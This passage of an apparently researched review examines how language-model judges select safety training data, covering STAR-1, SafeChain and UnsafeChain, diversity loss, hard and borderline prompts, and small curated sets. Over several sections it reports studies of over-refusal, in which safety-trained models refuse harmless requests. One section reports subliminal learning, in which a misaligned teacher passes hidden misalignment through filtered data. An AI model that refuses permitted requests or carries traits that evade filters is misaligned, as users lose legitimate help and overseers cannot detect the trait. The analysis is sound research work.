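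When the same model selects training data and grades the results, any bias may favour the comparison dataset rather than the one being tested. Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard to compare STAR-1 with SafeChain, whose data Llama Guard had selected. Any preference for that data would have helped SafeChain, so it can't explain an advantage for STAR-1.

### Traits that a filter cannot see

Even an unbiased judge can select data that pass on an unwanted trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed outputs that contained anything else and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. A student based on GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and about 60% afterwards.

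The same happened with more serious traits. A teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote number sequences, and Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open questions, compared with under 1% for students of a normal teacher. In another experiment, the teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. A judge removed solutions that showed signs of misalignment, much as one would filter safety reasoning, but the students still became misaligned.

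The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model or very closely matched ones. For example, number sequences from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher didn't affect a Qwen student. The student also has to train on the data, since showing it the same examples in a prompt had no such effect. Cloud and colleagues prove a limited version of the result. If teacher and student start with the same parameters and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student further from the teacher, and generally moves it closer, whatever the outputs are about.

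STAR-1 probably doesn't meet this condition, because DeepSeek-R1 comes from DeepSeek's own base model, while the models that Wang and colleagues trained come from Qwen and Llama. The condition is more likely to hold when a company uses one version of a model to write training data for another version of the same model. Training a model on its own answers also meets it, but an unchanged copy has no new trait to pass on. When the condition holds, comparing against a random sample from the same pool won't reveal the problem, because the teacher wrote those examples too.

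## How much variety does selection remove?

A judge that favours one model's writing can make a training set more uniform, but so can a judge with no such bias. A set can vary in its topics, the wording of its prompts, its answers, and the reasoning that leads to them. Selection can narrow one of these and barely affect the others, so a developer has to measure them separately.

### Measuring variety

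For topics, a common measure is the entropy of the category labels:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of examples in category $k$. The quantity $e^H$ is easier to read because it gives an effective number of categories. Eight equally common categories give 8. If a filter then passes 8% of the examples in four of them and 2% in the other four, the effective number falls to 6.6.

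For wording, researchers often use distinct-n, which is the number of different sequences of $n$ words in a text divided by the total number of such sequences. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so the samples compared should be the same length. For answers and reasoning, one can convert each text into an embedding $e_i$ and average the distances between all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

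This embedding spread can miss a good deal because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. Two refusals that follow the same script can look far apart if one concerns fraud and the other self-harm. When Schaffelder and Gatt compared human and model answers to the same general questions, the spread was 0.971 for the human answers and 0.951 for the models', a gap of about 2%. A measure based on shared words showed a clearer difference, 89 out of 100 against 80. For safety reasoning, it therefore makes sense to calculate distinct-n as well.

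### What one round of selection removes

A high threshold removes most of the variation in the score itself, and some of the variation in anything correlated with the score. Suppose that a trait, such as the length of an answer, has a correlation of $\rho$ with the judge's score, and that both follow bell curves. If the developer keeps the top share $x$, the fraction of the trait's variance that remains is

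$$1 - \rho^2\, i(x)\,\big(i(x) - z_x\big)$$

where $i(x)$ is the average score of the selected examples and $z_x$ is the cut-off, as in the earlier calculation of the cost of ties. For a filter that keeps 5.8%, like STAR-1's, about 15% of the variance in scores remains. A trait with a correlation of 0.5 keeps 79% of its variance, and one with a correlation of 0.2 keeps 97%. One round of selection therefore narrows a trait severely only if the judge's score depends heavily on it.

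Topics are more vulnerable, because a whole topic can have a low pass rate. An early example is *AlpaGasus* (2023), which had ChatGPT score general training examples from 0 to 5 and kept those above a threshold. Many coding examples fell below it, but a strict filter removes many examples of every kind, so the number removed doesn't by itself show a bias against code. A developer can check for bias before training by comparing the pass rate for each label with the average.

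### Repeated rounds

The loss can accumulate when developers train a model on selected outputs, generate new outputs from it and select again. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this leads. In their set-up, the model generates $K$ candidates, and a person or reward model picks one, with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's reward. The next model trains only on the winners. If $p_t$ is the distribution of outputs in round $t$, and $r_*$ is the highest reward the first model can reach, then

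$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The average rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance. But the average can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the increases must shrink towards zero, and so must the variance.

The result assumes that the reward function never changes, that rewards have an upper limit which the first model can at least approach, and that each new model perfectly reproduces the distribution of selected examples. It also concerns the variance of the reward, not variety in general. Ferbach and colleagues show that if the first model sometimes produces outputs with the maximum reward, the process converges to only those outputs, in their original proportions. In theory, a thousand different answers with the same top reward would all survive. Real training can still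 lose some of them because it uses finite samples and imperfect models.

Ferbach and colleagues also tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures, and the selection step kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. The more relevant test rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. That reward was not designed to favour any class, but the class sizes became steadily more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A safety judge could have the same effect if refusals of weapons requests are easier for it to assess than replies about self-harm.

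Adding real pictures prevented most of this. When two-thirds of the training data were real, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that preferences are fixed. In its model, people gradually come to like what the system produces. With selected outputs alone, the system can settle on a single output, and the starting point determines which one. With a large enough share of fixed reference data, it always settles on the same mix of outputs. A judge's preferences don't drift in this way unless developers train new judges on data that earlier ones selected.

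The main evidence for text is older and comes from a small model. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT-350M on human-written stories, had it write new stories, trained a fresh copy on those, and continued for six rounds.

| Stories written by | Distinct three-word sequences | Variety of sentence structure | Embedding spread |
|---|---|---|---|
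| People | 70.6% | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| First model | 44.2% | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| Sixth model | 38.6% | 1.96 | 42.5 |

*All three measures run from 0 to 100, and higher means more varied.*

These figures are for training without a filter. When Guo and colleagues discarded the least acceptable 20% of the stories in each round, variety in wording and sentence structure fell much further. They suggest that quality filters tend to favour common, less inventive text. Their filter was a small classifier of grammatical acceptability, so the experiment shows that mild filtering can speed up the loss, but not how much variety a modern judge would remove. Mixing in new human-written stories helped only a little, perhaps because they made up a fifth of the training data.

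Most of the loss of variety in wording occurred when a model replaced people as the author, before any filtering or repetition. Some of that loss probably reflects sampling settings that favour likely words. STAR-1 selected examples only once, so the results about repeated rounds don't apply to it directly, but a single model wrote all of its answers.

### STAR-1's balancing rule

Wang and colleagues tried to protect variety when they cut 2,368 top-scored examples to 1,000. Each example $x$ has a source, which is one of 18 prompt collections, and a category of harm. If $s$ and $c$ are the shares of the remaining examples with the same source and the same category, the rule calculates

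$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if either share is below average} \\ s\,c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and removes the example with the highest value. It repeats this until 1,000 examples remain. Although Wang and colleagues call the value a probability, nothing is drawn at random.

Suppose one source supplies 40% of the examples and one category accounts for 30%. An example with both labels has a value of 0.12. An example from the same source in a category with only 5% of the examples has a value of zero, because 5% is below the average of 12.5% for eight categories. The rule therefore cuts the largest combinations of source and category first and protects anything with a rare label. According to Wang and colleagues, the final set is much more balanced than the pool of 40,961.

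However, the rule can only remove examples, so it can't add to a category that the judge has nearly emptied. A hypothetical topic that forms 1% of a pool of 41,000 has 410 examples. If only 2% of them pass the filter, 8 remain, compared with 24 at STAR-1's overall rate of 5.8%. Even if balancing keeps all 8, the topic makes up 0.8% of the final 1,000, down from 1% of the pool. At the same 2% pass rate, a subtopic with 41 examples has a 44% chance of disappearing. To end up with 50 examples on the topic, the developer would need about 2,500 candidates on it, six times as many as the pool contains.

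Source labels are also an imperfect guide to variety. Wang and colleagues report that five of the 18 collections draw on the same set of attack prompts, which Anthropic gathered, and that a sixth draws on one of those five. Taking examples evenly from these six would give less variety than the labels suggest.

All examples with the same source and category have the same discard value, so the rule treats a near-copy the same as the only example of its kind. Wang and colleagues had already removed similar prompts, which reduces repeated wording in the prompts, but they describe no such step for the answers or the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the answers and reasoning from a single template, which included a sample phrase for citing the policy. The harassment policy also contains a sample refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request," and the answer about harassing witnesses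 in the STAR-1 example opens with those exact words. Balancing the labels can't restore ways of reasoning or refusing that the template discouraged. Wang and colleagues report how the categories and sources are distributed but not how varied the answers are, so it is unclear how much the judge's selection reduced that variety further.

### Does variety make models safer?

Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* that the quality of training data mainly helps a model on inputs like those it trained on, while variety mainly helps on unfamiliar ones, and that the two often trade off. Attackers deliberately write unfamiliar prompts, so variety plausibly matters more for safety than for many other skills. But the survey covers language model training in general, and direct tests on safety have had more mixed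 results.

To test variety of authorship, Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama models on answers to ordinary questions. The answers came from either one Llama model or four models from different companies. Training on answers from four models made the fine-tuned models' answers less predictable than training on answers from one, but they were still much more predictable than those of models trained on human answers. The researchers then gave the models harmful requests combined with known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and counted the answers that were both harmful and of high quality.

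For the 8-billion-parameter model, the version trained on a single author's answers produced 36% of these dangerous answers, compared with 25% for an even split among the four versions tested. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the result depended on the size of the models that wrote the training data. With several authors, larger ones led to more dangerous answers, but with a single author, a medium-sized one led to fewer than a small one. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that training on large models from different companies may give a model conflicting rules about what to refuse. The training data contained no deliberate safety examples, a Llama model did the grading, and the authors differed in style and safety training as well as in number. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of variety, but it does show that adding authors can make a model less safe.

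Topic variety has somewhat better support. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a model less safe. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general examples, added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483, and compared ways of choosing them. A reward model graded answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). With no safety examples, the average grade was 2.37.

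| How the safety examples were chosen | 100 added | 150 added | 250 added | 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Equal numbers from each category of harm | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Refusals only, equal numbers from each category | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Refusals only, most typical of each category | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The paper's abstract reports up to 41% less harmfulness with 0.05% more data. The 41% is the drop from 2.37 to 1.39 after adding 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%. Adding 100 random examples reduced harmfulness by 22%. The 1.39 comes from a single run, and the same method did slightly worse with 150 examples than with 100, so some of its advantage over random selection was probably luck.

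Balancing the categories made almost no difference with 100 examples and a modest one with 150. Choosing only refusals of harmful requests helped more, although it makes the answers less varied. The best sets for this test therefore covered many topics but had similar answers. However, the test favours refusals, and Pham and colleagues found that models refused more harmless requests as the number of safety examples grew. The number of examples also mattered more than how they were selected. With 250 random examples the model scored 0.95, better than any method achieved with 150.

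Neither Pham and colleagues nor the most recent study of variety in selection used a judge's quality scores. The recent study, *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026), examined why random selection so often rivals methods that look for difficult examples. It tested five difficulty scores, all calculated from the trained model's own behaviour, such as how low a probability the model gives the correct answer. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, random selection usually did about as well as the best of the five scores.

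Their explanation is coverage, meaning how closely the selected examples resemble the whole pool. They grouped the pool into clusters by embedding and compared each cluster's share of the pool, $P$, with its share of the selected set, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M_j = \frac{P_j + Q_j}{2}$$

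The divergence between the selected set and the pool is zero when both have the same mix of clusters. Random selection had the lowest divergence in every comparison, and lower divergence was associated with higher accuracy (correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). Those correlations probably overstate the effect, because they combine sets containing from 1% to 75% of the pool, and a larger set both resembles the pool more closely and gives the model more training data. Pandia and colleagues leave open whether lower divergence causes higher accuracy.

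They then selected for coverage directly, by dividing the data into as many clusters as the number of examples they wanted and taking one example from each. On the multiple-choice sets, this was about as good as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a more varied training set, the results depended on the test. With 5% of the data, coverage selection scored higher than random selection on general knowledge (62.6% vs. 61.2%) but lower on programming (31.8% vs. 36.5%). With 25%, it scored higher on programming (40.2% vs. 37.5%). Picking the most difficult example in each cluster, instead of a random one, did not improve results.

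None of these tests measured safety, and coverage may be the wrong target for safety data. A set with perfect coverage reproduces the pool's imbalances, and in STAR-1's pool some categories and sources were heavily over-represented. A random 1,000 examples from that pool would have low divergence from it but also low category entropy. In the hypothetical case above, a random sample of the same size would contain about 10 examples on the topic that forms 1% of the pool, barely more than the 8 the judge selected. If a topic is rare in the pool but dangerous in use, the developer has to include more examples of it than a representative sample would contain.

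## What happens to hard and borderline prompts?

Selection can change the difficulty of a training set as well as its topics. Hard prompts are those that the model being trained tends to answer unsafely. If the judge keeps only examples with safe answers, hard prompts are the most likely to be removed, and the model trains mostly on requests it already handles well. Borderline prompts are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or requests on which people disagree. Developers can exclude these even earlier by collecting only clearly harmful prompts or setting doubtful ones aside.

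### How hard prompts drop out

The effect is clearest in SafeChain, which keeps a prompt only if all five answers to it are safe. By the earlier calculation, this rule keeps 77% of the prompts that the answering model handles safely 95% of the time, but only 3% of those it handles safely half the time.

The effect on a whole pool depends on how many prompts of each kind it contains. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) used 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, which was also SafeChain's source. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered each prompt 64 times, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers labelled it so. The table applies SafeChain's rule to the paper's counts, using the midpoint of each reported range as the chance of a harmful answer.

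| How often the answers were harmful | Prompts in the pool | Expected to pass | Share of the pool | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2,607 | 2,607 | 52% | 68% |
| Under 10% | 1,243 | 993 | 25% | 26% |
| 10% to 20% | 339 | 150 | 7% | 4% |
| 20% to 40% | 370 | 62 | 7% | 2% |
| 40% or more | 441 | 6 | 9% | 0.2% |

The rule removes about a quarter of the pool, but more than 90% of the prompts that drew harmful answers at least 20% of the time. SafeChain will have removed different shares, because it used a larger answering model and its pool included harmless prompts.

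Only 5 of the 5,000 prompts got no safe answer in 64 attempts. The loss therefore comes mainly from the rule, which rejects a prompt for one bad answer even when four good ones are available.

STAR-1 loses hard prompts less directly. DeepSeek-R1 was given the safety policy, so it may have given perfect answers to many prompts that a model with 1.5 billion parameters would fail. But it answered each prompt only once, and STAR-1 dropped the prompt if that answer fell short. How much this mattered depends on whether the prompts that are hard for DeepSeek-R1 are also hard for the models being trained.

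When a model writes its own training answers, the prompts dropped for lack of an acceptable answer are the ones that model itself failed on. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3 8B to refuse about 40,000 requests for political manipulation and kept the answers that a classifier accepted as refusals. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (almost 20%) had no accepted refusal. Retrying with progressively firmer instructions reduced that number to 79.

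### UnsafeChain's hard cases

*UnsafeChain* (Tomar, Nakov and Wang, 2025) reverses the usual rule by selecting prompts that draw unsafe answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output answers each prompt, and Llama Guard checks the answer. The pipeline discards prompts whose answers are safe. For the rest, GPT-4.1 writes a replacement answer with step-by-step reasoning, and the example enters the dataset only if Llama Guard labels the replacement safe. The full dataset has 13,604 examples, about three-quarters of them from WildJailbreak. The rest include policy-violating requests, mathematics, programming and factual questions.

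The paper describes the replacements as corrections that teach a model to recover from unsafe behaviour. But the published instructions give GPT-4.1 only the prompt, so in effect it writes a fresh answer. The training examples also leave out the unsafe answer, so they show good answers to hard prompts, which may well be useful, but not how to correct a bad one.

To test whether hardness matters, Tomar and colleagues trained three reasoning models on 1,000 hard cases and on 1,000 examples drawn at random from UnsafeChain. They also trained the models on STAR-1. The table gives the safety rates.

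| Model | Training set | WildJailbreak | StrongReject | JailbreakBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 64.8% | 31.6% | 53.0% | 95.0% |
| 8B | STAR-1 | 67.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% | 95.5% |
| 8B | Random 1,000 | 65.6% | 35.0% | 56.0% | 96.5% |
| 8B | Hard 1,000 | 73.6% | 44.0% | 59.7% | 95.0% |
| 7B | None | 60.8% | 32.0% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| 7B | STAR-1 | 65.2% | 31.0% | 54.7% | 95.5% |
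| 7B | Random 1,000 | 61.6% | 26.0% | 52.7% | 96.0% |
| 7B | Hard 1,000 | 62.0% | 30.0% | 51.3% | 96.0% |
| 1.5B | None | 38.4% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 95.0% |
| 1.5B | STAR-1 | 36.4% | 4.0% | 50.0% | 92.0% |
| 1.5B | Random 1,000 | 37.2% | 7.0% | 44.3% | 95.0% |
| 1.5B | Hard 1,000 | 35.2% | 9.0% | 47.7% | 96.0% |

On these safety tests, the hard set beat the random one in 8 comparisons, lost in 3 and tied in 1. When the tests of mathematics, programming, factual accuracy and general quality are included, the record was 18 wins, 15 losses and 3 ties. Ten of the 12 safety margins were four points or less, and the two larger ones came from the 8B model. The 9-point gap on StrongReject amounts to nine answers, because that test has only 100 prompts. The 8-point gap on WildJailbreak is about two standard errors, so it is weak evidence at best.

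The comparison with STAR-1 is weaker evidence than Tomar and colleagues suggest. They write that the hard set won 21 of 36 comparisons, lost 14 and tied 1, but their results tables show 15 wins, 17 losses and 4 ties. On the safety tests alone, the tables show 5 wins and 7 losses. The two sets were less than three points apart in 24 of the 36 comparisons. The sets also differ in who wrote the answers and whether the reasoning cites a policy, so even a clear win would not have shown that hardness was responsible.

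Two features of the experiment could hide a real benefit. First, the random set probably contains many hard cases, since it comes from a dataset built around them. Not every prompt in that dataset is hard, though. Only 126 of its 213 StrongReject prompts had drawn unsafe answers. Second, the training was light. Tomar and colleagues trained a small number of added parameters for two passes over the data, while Wang and colleagues trained the whole model for five. Training on STAR-1 raised the 8B model's safety rate on WildJailbreak from 65% to 68% in Tomar's study and from 53% to 93% in Wang's. Training that barely changes a model can't show much about which examples are best. The full UnsafeChain dataset did better than the hard 1,000 on most of the safety tests, but it is nearly 14 times as large.

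### A cleaner test of hardness

Gupta and colleagues isolated the effect of difficulty better. They used only prompts that the model had answered safely at least once and harmfully at least once, and paired each with one of the model's safe answers. They trained on either the hardest half or a random half. A prompt that appeared in both sets had the same answer in each, so only the choice of prompts differed. In further runs, they added an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, which the model had answered helpfully.

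| Training data | Attack success rate, 8B | Harmless look-alikes refused, 8B | Attack success rate, 3B | Harmless look-alikes refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

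*Both measures use held-out WildJailbreak prompts.*

When the training data contained only harmful prompts, difficulty made little difference, because training on either the hardest half or the random half pushed the attack success rate close to zero. When the data also included harmless look-alikes, the attack success rate was about 3 percentage points lower with the hardest half than with the random half, but the models' refusal rate on the look-alikes was 14 to 19 points higher.

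A filter that loses hard prompts therefore probably makes a model somewhat easier to attack and somewhat less likely to refuse harmless requests. A rule like SafeChain's could reduce safety by more than 3 points, because about two-thirds of the prompts that pass in the calculation above are ones the model always answers safely, and the random half contained no such prompts. Both models come from the Llama 3 family, so the size of the effect in other families is unknown.

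The way a developer keeps hard prompts can also affect how often the model refuses safe ones. López-Ávila and colleagues paired each failed prompt with a stock refusal written for another prompt. When they trained on these pairs along with harmless examples from SafeChain, the model refused 25.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, compared with 15.2% when they dropped the failed prompts. The difference disappeared when they replaced SafeChain's answers to the harmless prompts with the model's own (4.4% and 5.2%).

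### STAR-1's missing borderline prompts

Wang and colleagues removed the borderline prompts from STAR-1 before the judge scored anything. They set aside prompts that fitted none of the eight categories, including disputed ones such as political topics that countries treat differently, and kept only instructions that they considered harmful by consensus.

The trained models then showed over-refusal, turning down harmless requests. Wang and colleagues measured this on XSTest, counting a partial refusal as half a refusal. To reduce it, they added the harmless rewrites of STAR-1's prompts described earlier. GPT-4o used a different rubric for these rewrites, with a criterion, absent from the original rubric, that gives refusals the lowest score.

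Adding as many as 915 of these examples cut over-refusal from 31.1% to 21.9%, averaged over two models, but raised the share of unsafe answers from 6.0% to 9.7%. In relative terms, over-refusal fell by about 30% and unsafe answers rose by about 60%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many of a system's users send harmful requests. GPT-4o wrote the additional prompts and judged the answers, and it also graded XSTest.

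The additions replace only one kind of borderline prompt. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to write requests that nobody could find suspicious. One of their examples turns a question about making a bomb into one about a baking soda volcano. Such prompts can teach a model that alarming words are sometimes harmless, but reasonable people wouldn't disagree about them, so the politically disputed prompts remained excluded.

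### What causes the over-refusal?

The improvement fits the idea that missing look-alikes caused the problem, but doesn't prove it. STAR-1 originally contained only harmful prompts, so any harmless examples might have helped by showing the model that it should sometimes comply.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared these two explanations in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They trained models to refuse harmful prompts and added either about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples or 248 look-alikes, which GPT-4o made by removing the harmful part of the training prompts. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 17% of OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts. It refused nearly 100% after training with the ordinary examples and 59% after training with the look-alikes. Slightly more attacks succeeded after training with the look-alikes (2% to 8% on three tests) than with the ordinary examples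 (0% to 1%).

The size of this gap may be unusual. With the ordinary examples, the model refused 96% of school mathematics questions, which suggests unusually aggressive training. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for keywords. But another of their results supports the same conclusion. When they reworded the look-alikes to be less and less similar to the harmful originals, the refusal rate fell from 71% to 45%. One explanation, from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is that training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others that it processes similarly.

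Training a model to refuse one kind of request can make it refuse unrelated harmless ones. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B only on refusals of political manipulation, its over-refusal on XSTest, which is not a political test, rose from 2% to 74%. Other training data came from pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts cut refusals of new harmless prompts of this kind from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of their harmful counterparts fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

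The wording of the safety answers also makes models refuse safe prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones, and changed only the form of the safety answers. When the answers opened with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. When the answers gave only the reasons, it complied with 71%. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Kim and Kim added no borderline prompts, so a lack of them can't be the only reason models refuse safe prompts.

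This may apply to STAR-1, whose harassment policy includes a stock refusal to use in the answers. The effect could be weaker there, because a reasoning model reasons about the request before refusing. Kim and Kim found less over-refusal when the stock sentence came at the end of the answer than at the beginning.

A judge's bias toward refusal is the least tested explanation. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of requests to get around unjust or absurd rules, a model judge agreed almost perfectly with two human reviewers on whether an answer helped, deflected or refused, but it found harm in answers more often than they did. A judge with that tendency would discard some acceptable, helpful answers to borderline prompts and keep the refusals. STAR-1's judge had fewer chances to do this because its main pool held prompts already labelled harmful, for which refusal was usually right. It could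 still have favoured flat refusals over safe partial answers. Counting refusals before and after selection would be a simple first check.

Of these explanations, the lack of look-alikes has the most direct support, and stock refusals probably make the problem worse. The mechanism is less clear. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing remedies do little to explain why models trained on correct labels still refuse harmless requests.

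### Who decides the disputed cases?

Users will still send the disputed prompts that were set aside. The trained model has to respond to them, and if its safety data consist mostly of refusals, it will probably tend to refuse. In STAR-1, which prompts counted as disputed depended on categories and policies that Wang and colleagues based partly on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and on GPT-4o's judgments of which prompts fitted them.

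A different judge could have classified the borderline prompts differently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six judges to classify prompts as safe, unsafe or dual-use, meaning open to both good and bad uses. On violence, crime and similar subjects, every judge called fewer than 10% of the prompts safe. On automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, the share called safe ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 27B to 81% for Llama 3.3 70B. A developer who kept only the prompts judged safe, or only those judged unsafe, would get a very different set depending on which of these two models was the judge.

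The judges' verdicts on answers also differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the answers in this second group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while GPT-4o mini gave them all the same safety verdict. Never giving such advice is a defensible policy, but a developer who used Haiku as a filter might adopt it without meaning to.

Evidence from other languages is mixed. In *AfriGuard* (2026), human reviewers agreed with more than 87% of a judge's safety labels for answers in African languages. The reviewers were checking labels the judge had already given, which may have raised agreement, and a high average can hide disagreement on the few disputed prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a clear failure by a judge. When asked in English, two models refused to explain how to run a deepfake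 advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission. When asked in Telugu, one of them listed the steps and added a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the answer because of that section. This is a single example, but it resembles the way an apology can sway a judge.

A more accurate judge would have caught the deepfake answer, but accuracy can't settle cases on which informed people disagree. López-Ávila and colleagues treat the line between political persuasion and legitimate political information as something to decide for each deployment. A civics tutor, for example, may need to refuse targeted propaganda while answering factual questions about the same election. Llama Guard 3's elections category covers only false information about how voting works, so a developer who used the model as the judge could not enforce that line, however reliably the model applied its definition.

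## Do small selected sets beat large ones?

The idea that a small training set can be enough came from general-purpose models. *LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples that people had carefully chosen, and the model performed about as well as models trained on far more. In the same year, AlpaGasus used a language model judge to cut 52,000 general examples to 9,000. Two later projects, LIMO and s1, reported similar results for reasoning with 817 and 1,000 examples. Wang and colleagues cite this work as their reason for expecting a thousand examples to be enough for safety.

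A small selected set usually differs from a large one in how its examples were written as well as in size. Isolating the effect of size requires comparing a whole pool with a random sample of it, and isolating the effect of selection requires comparing the selected set with a random baseline. In all 11 single-pool comparisons below, the larger set did better on safety alone, though often by very little. Small sets beat large ones when their examples came from a different pool, or when the result also counted refusals of harmless requests.

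### STAR-1's training results

Wang and colleagues trained five reasoning models on the 1,000 examples in STAR-1. Each model went through the examples five times, which took only 40 parameter updates. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. The table gives average safety rates over four tests.

| Model | Before | After STAR-1 | Ordinary chat version of the model | Share of unsafe answers removed |
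|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 81.6% | 85% |
| 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 80.7% | 88% |
| 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 85.0% | 88% |
| 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 86.5% | 88% |
| 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 88.0% | 88% |

Training on STAR-1 removed nearly the same share of unsafe answers from every model. The safety gain shrank from 54.5 points for the smallest model to 27.7 for the largest. Wang and colleagues describe this as a diminishing return, but the larger models gained less because they gave fewer unsafe answers to begin with. The average score on five reasoning tests fell by about one point.

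For the two smallest models, Wang and colleagues also compared STAR-1 with other training sets.

| Training set | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| 1,000 random SafeChain examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| All 40,000 SafeChain examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| 1,000 medium-scored examples from STAR-1's pool | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| 1,000 top-scored examples (STAR-1) | 90.3% | 93.3% |

STAR-1 beat a set 40 times its size by an average of 20.9 points. Most of that gap can't be credited to the judge, because the medium-scored examples already beat the random SafeChain examples by 13.4 points. Those two sets differ in their prompts, in the model that wrote the answers and in whether that model had a written policy. SafeChain also includes harmless prompts, so 1,000 of its examples contain fewer harmful requests.

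The effect of the judge's score is the gap between the medium-scored and top-scored examples, which averages 11.9 points. The top-scored set did better on every test with both models, by 5.7 to 20.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap may still misstate what selection adds, because the medium-scored examples averaged 7.7 out of 10, and a random 1,000 would do better or worse depending on how the rest of the pool scored. Wang and colleagues describe balancing categories and sources only for the top-scored set, so the balancing could account for some of the gap.

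The comparison includes no model trained on a random 1,000 examples from STAR-1's own pool, or on all 40,961, so it can't show what effect using fewer examples had. Its only test of size is between the two SafeChain sets, where the larger one did better by 5.2 and 3.5 points. The largest part of that difference came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 prompts.

In another of the paper's tests, Wang and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the same 1,000 examples and trained on the answers alone. This lowered the average safety rate of three reasoning models by 18.5 points, compared with the 11.9 points above.

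### Other teams' results with STAR-1

Two other teams trained the same kinds of model on STAR-1 and got very different results. In Tomar and colleagues' rerun, the average safety rate over the same four tests rose by 6 points for the 8B model and 1.5 for the 7B model, compared with the gains of 39 and 48 that Wang and colleagues had measured. The 1.5B model gained 10 points, but only because its score on JailbreakBench rose from an oddly low 1% to 50%. It became less safe on the other three tests.

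One likely reason is the light training described earlier. Another is that the published code cuts off each response after 512 tokens (words or word fragments). A reasoning model can use all of them before it starts its answer, so the grader may often have judged unfinished reasoning. Tomar and colleagues had similar trouble with SafeChain. Training the 7B model on it lowered the safety rate on StrongReject from 31.9% to 26.5%, whereas the original paper reported a rise from 36.4% to 53.4%. Their rerun gives more reason to think that small sets need enough training than to think that STAR-1's original results were wrong.

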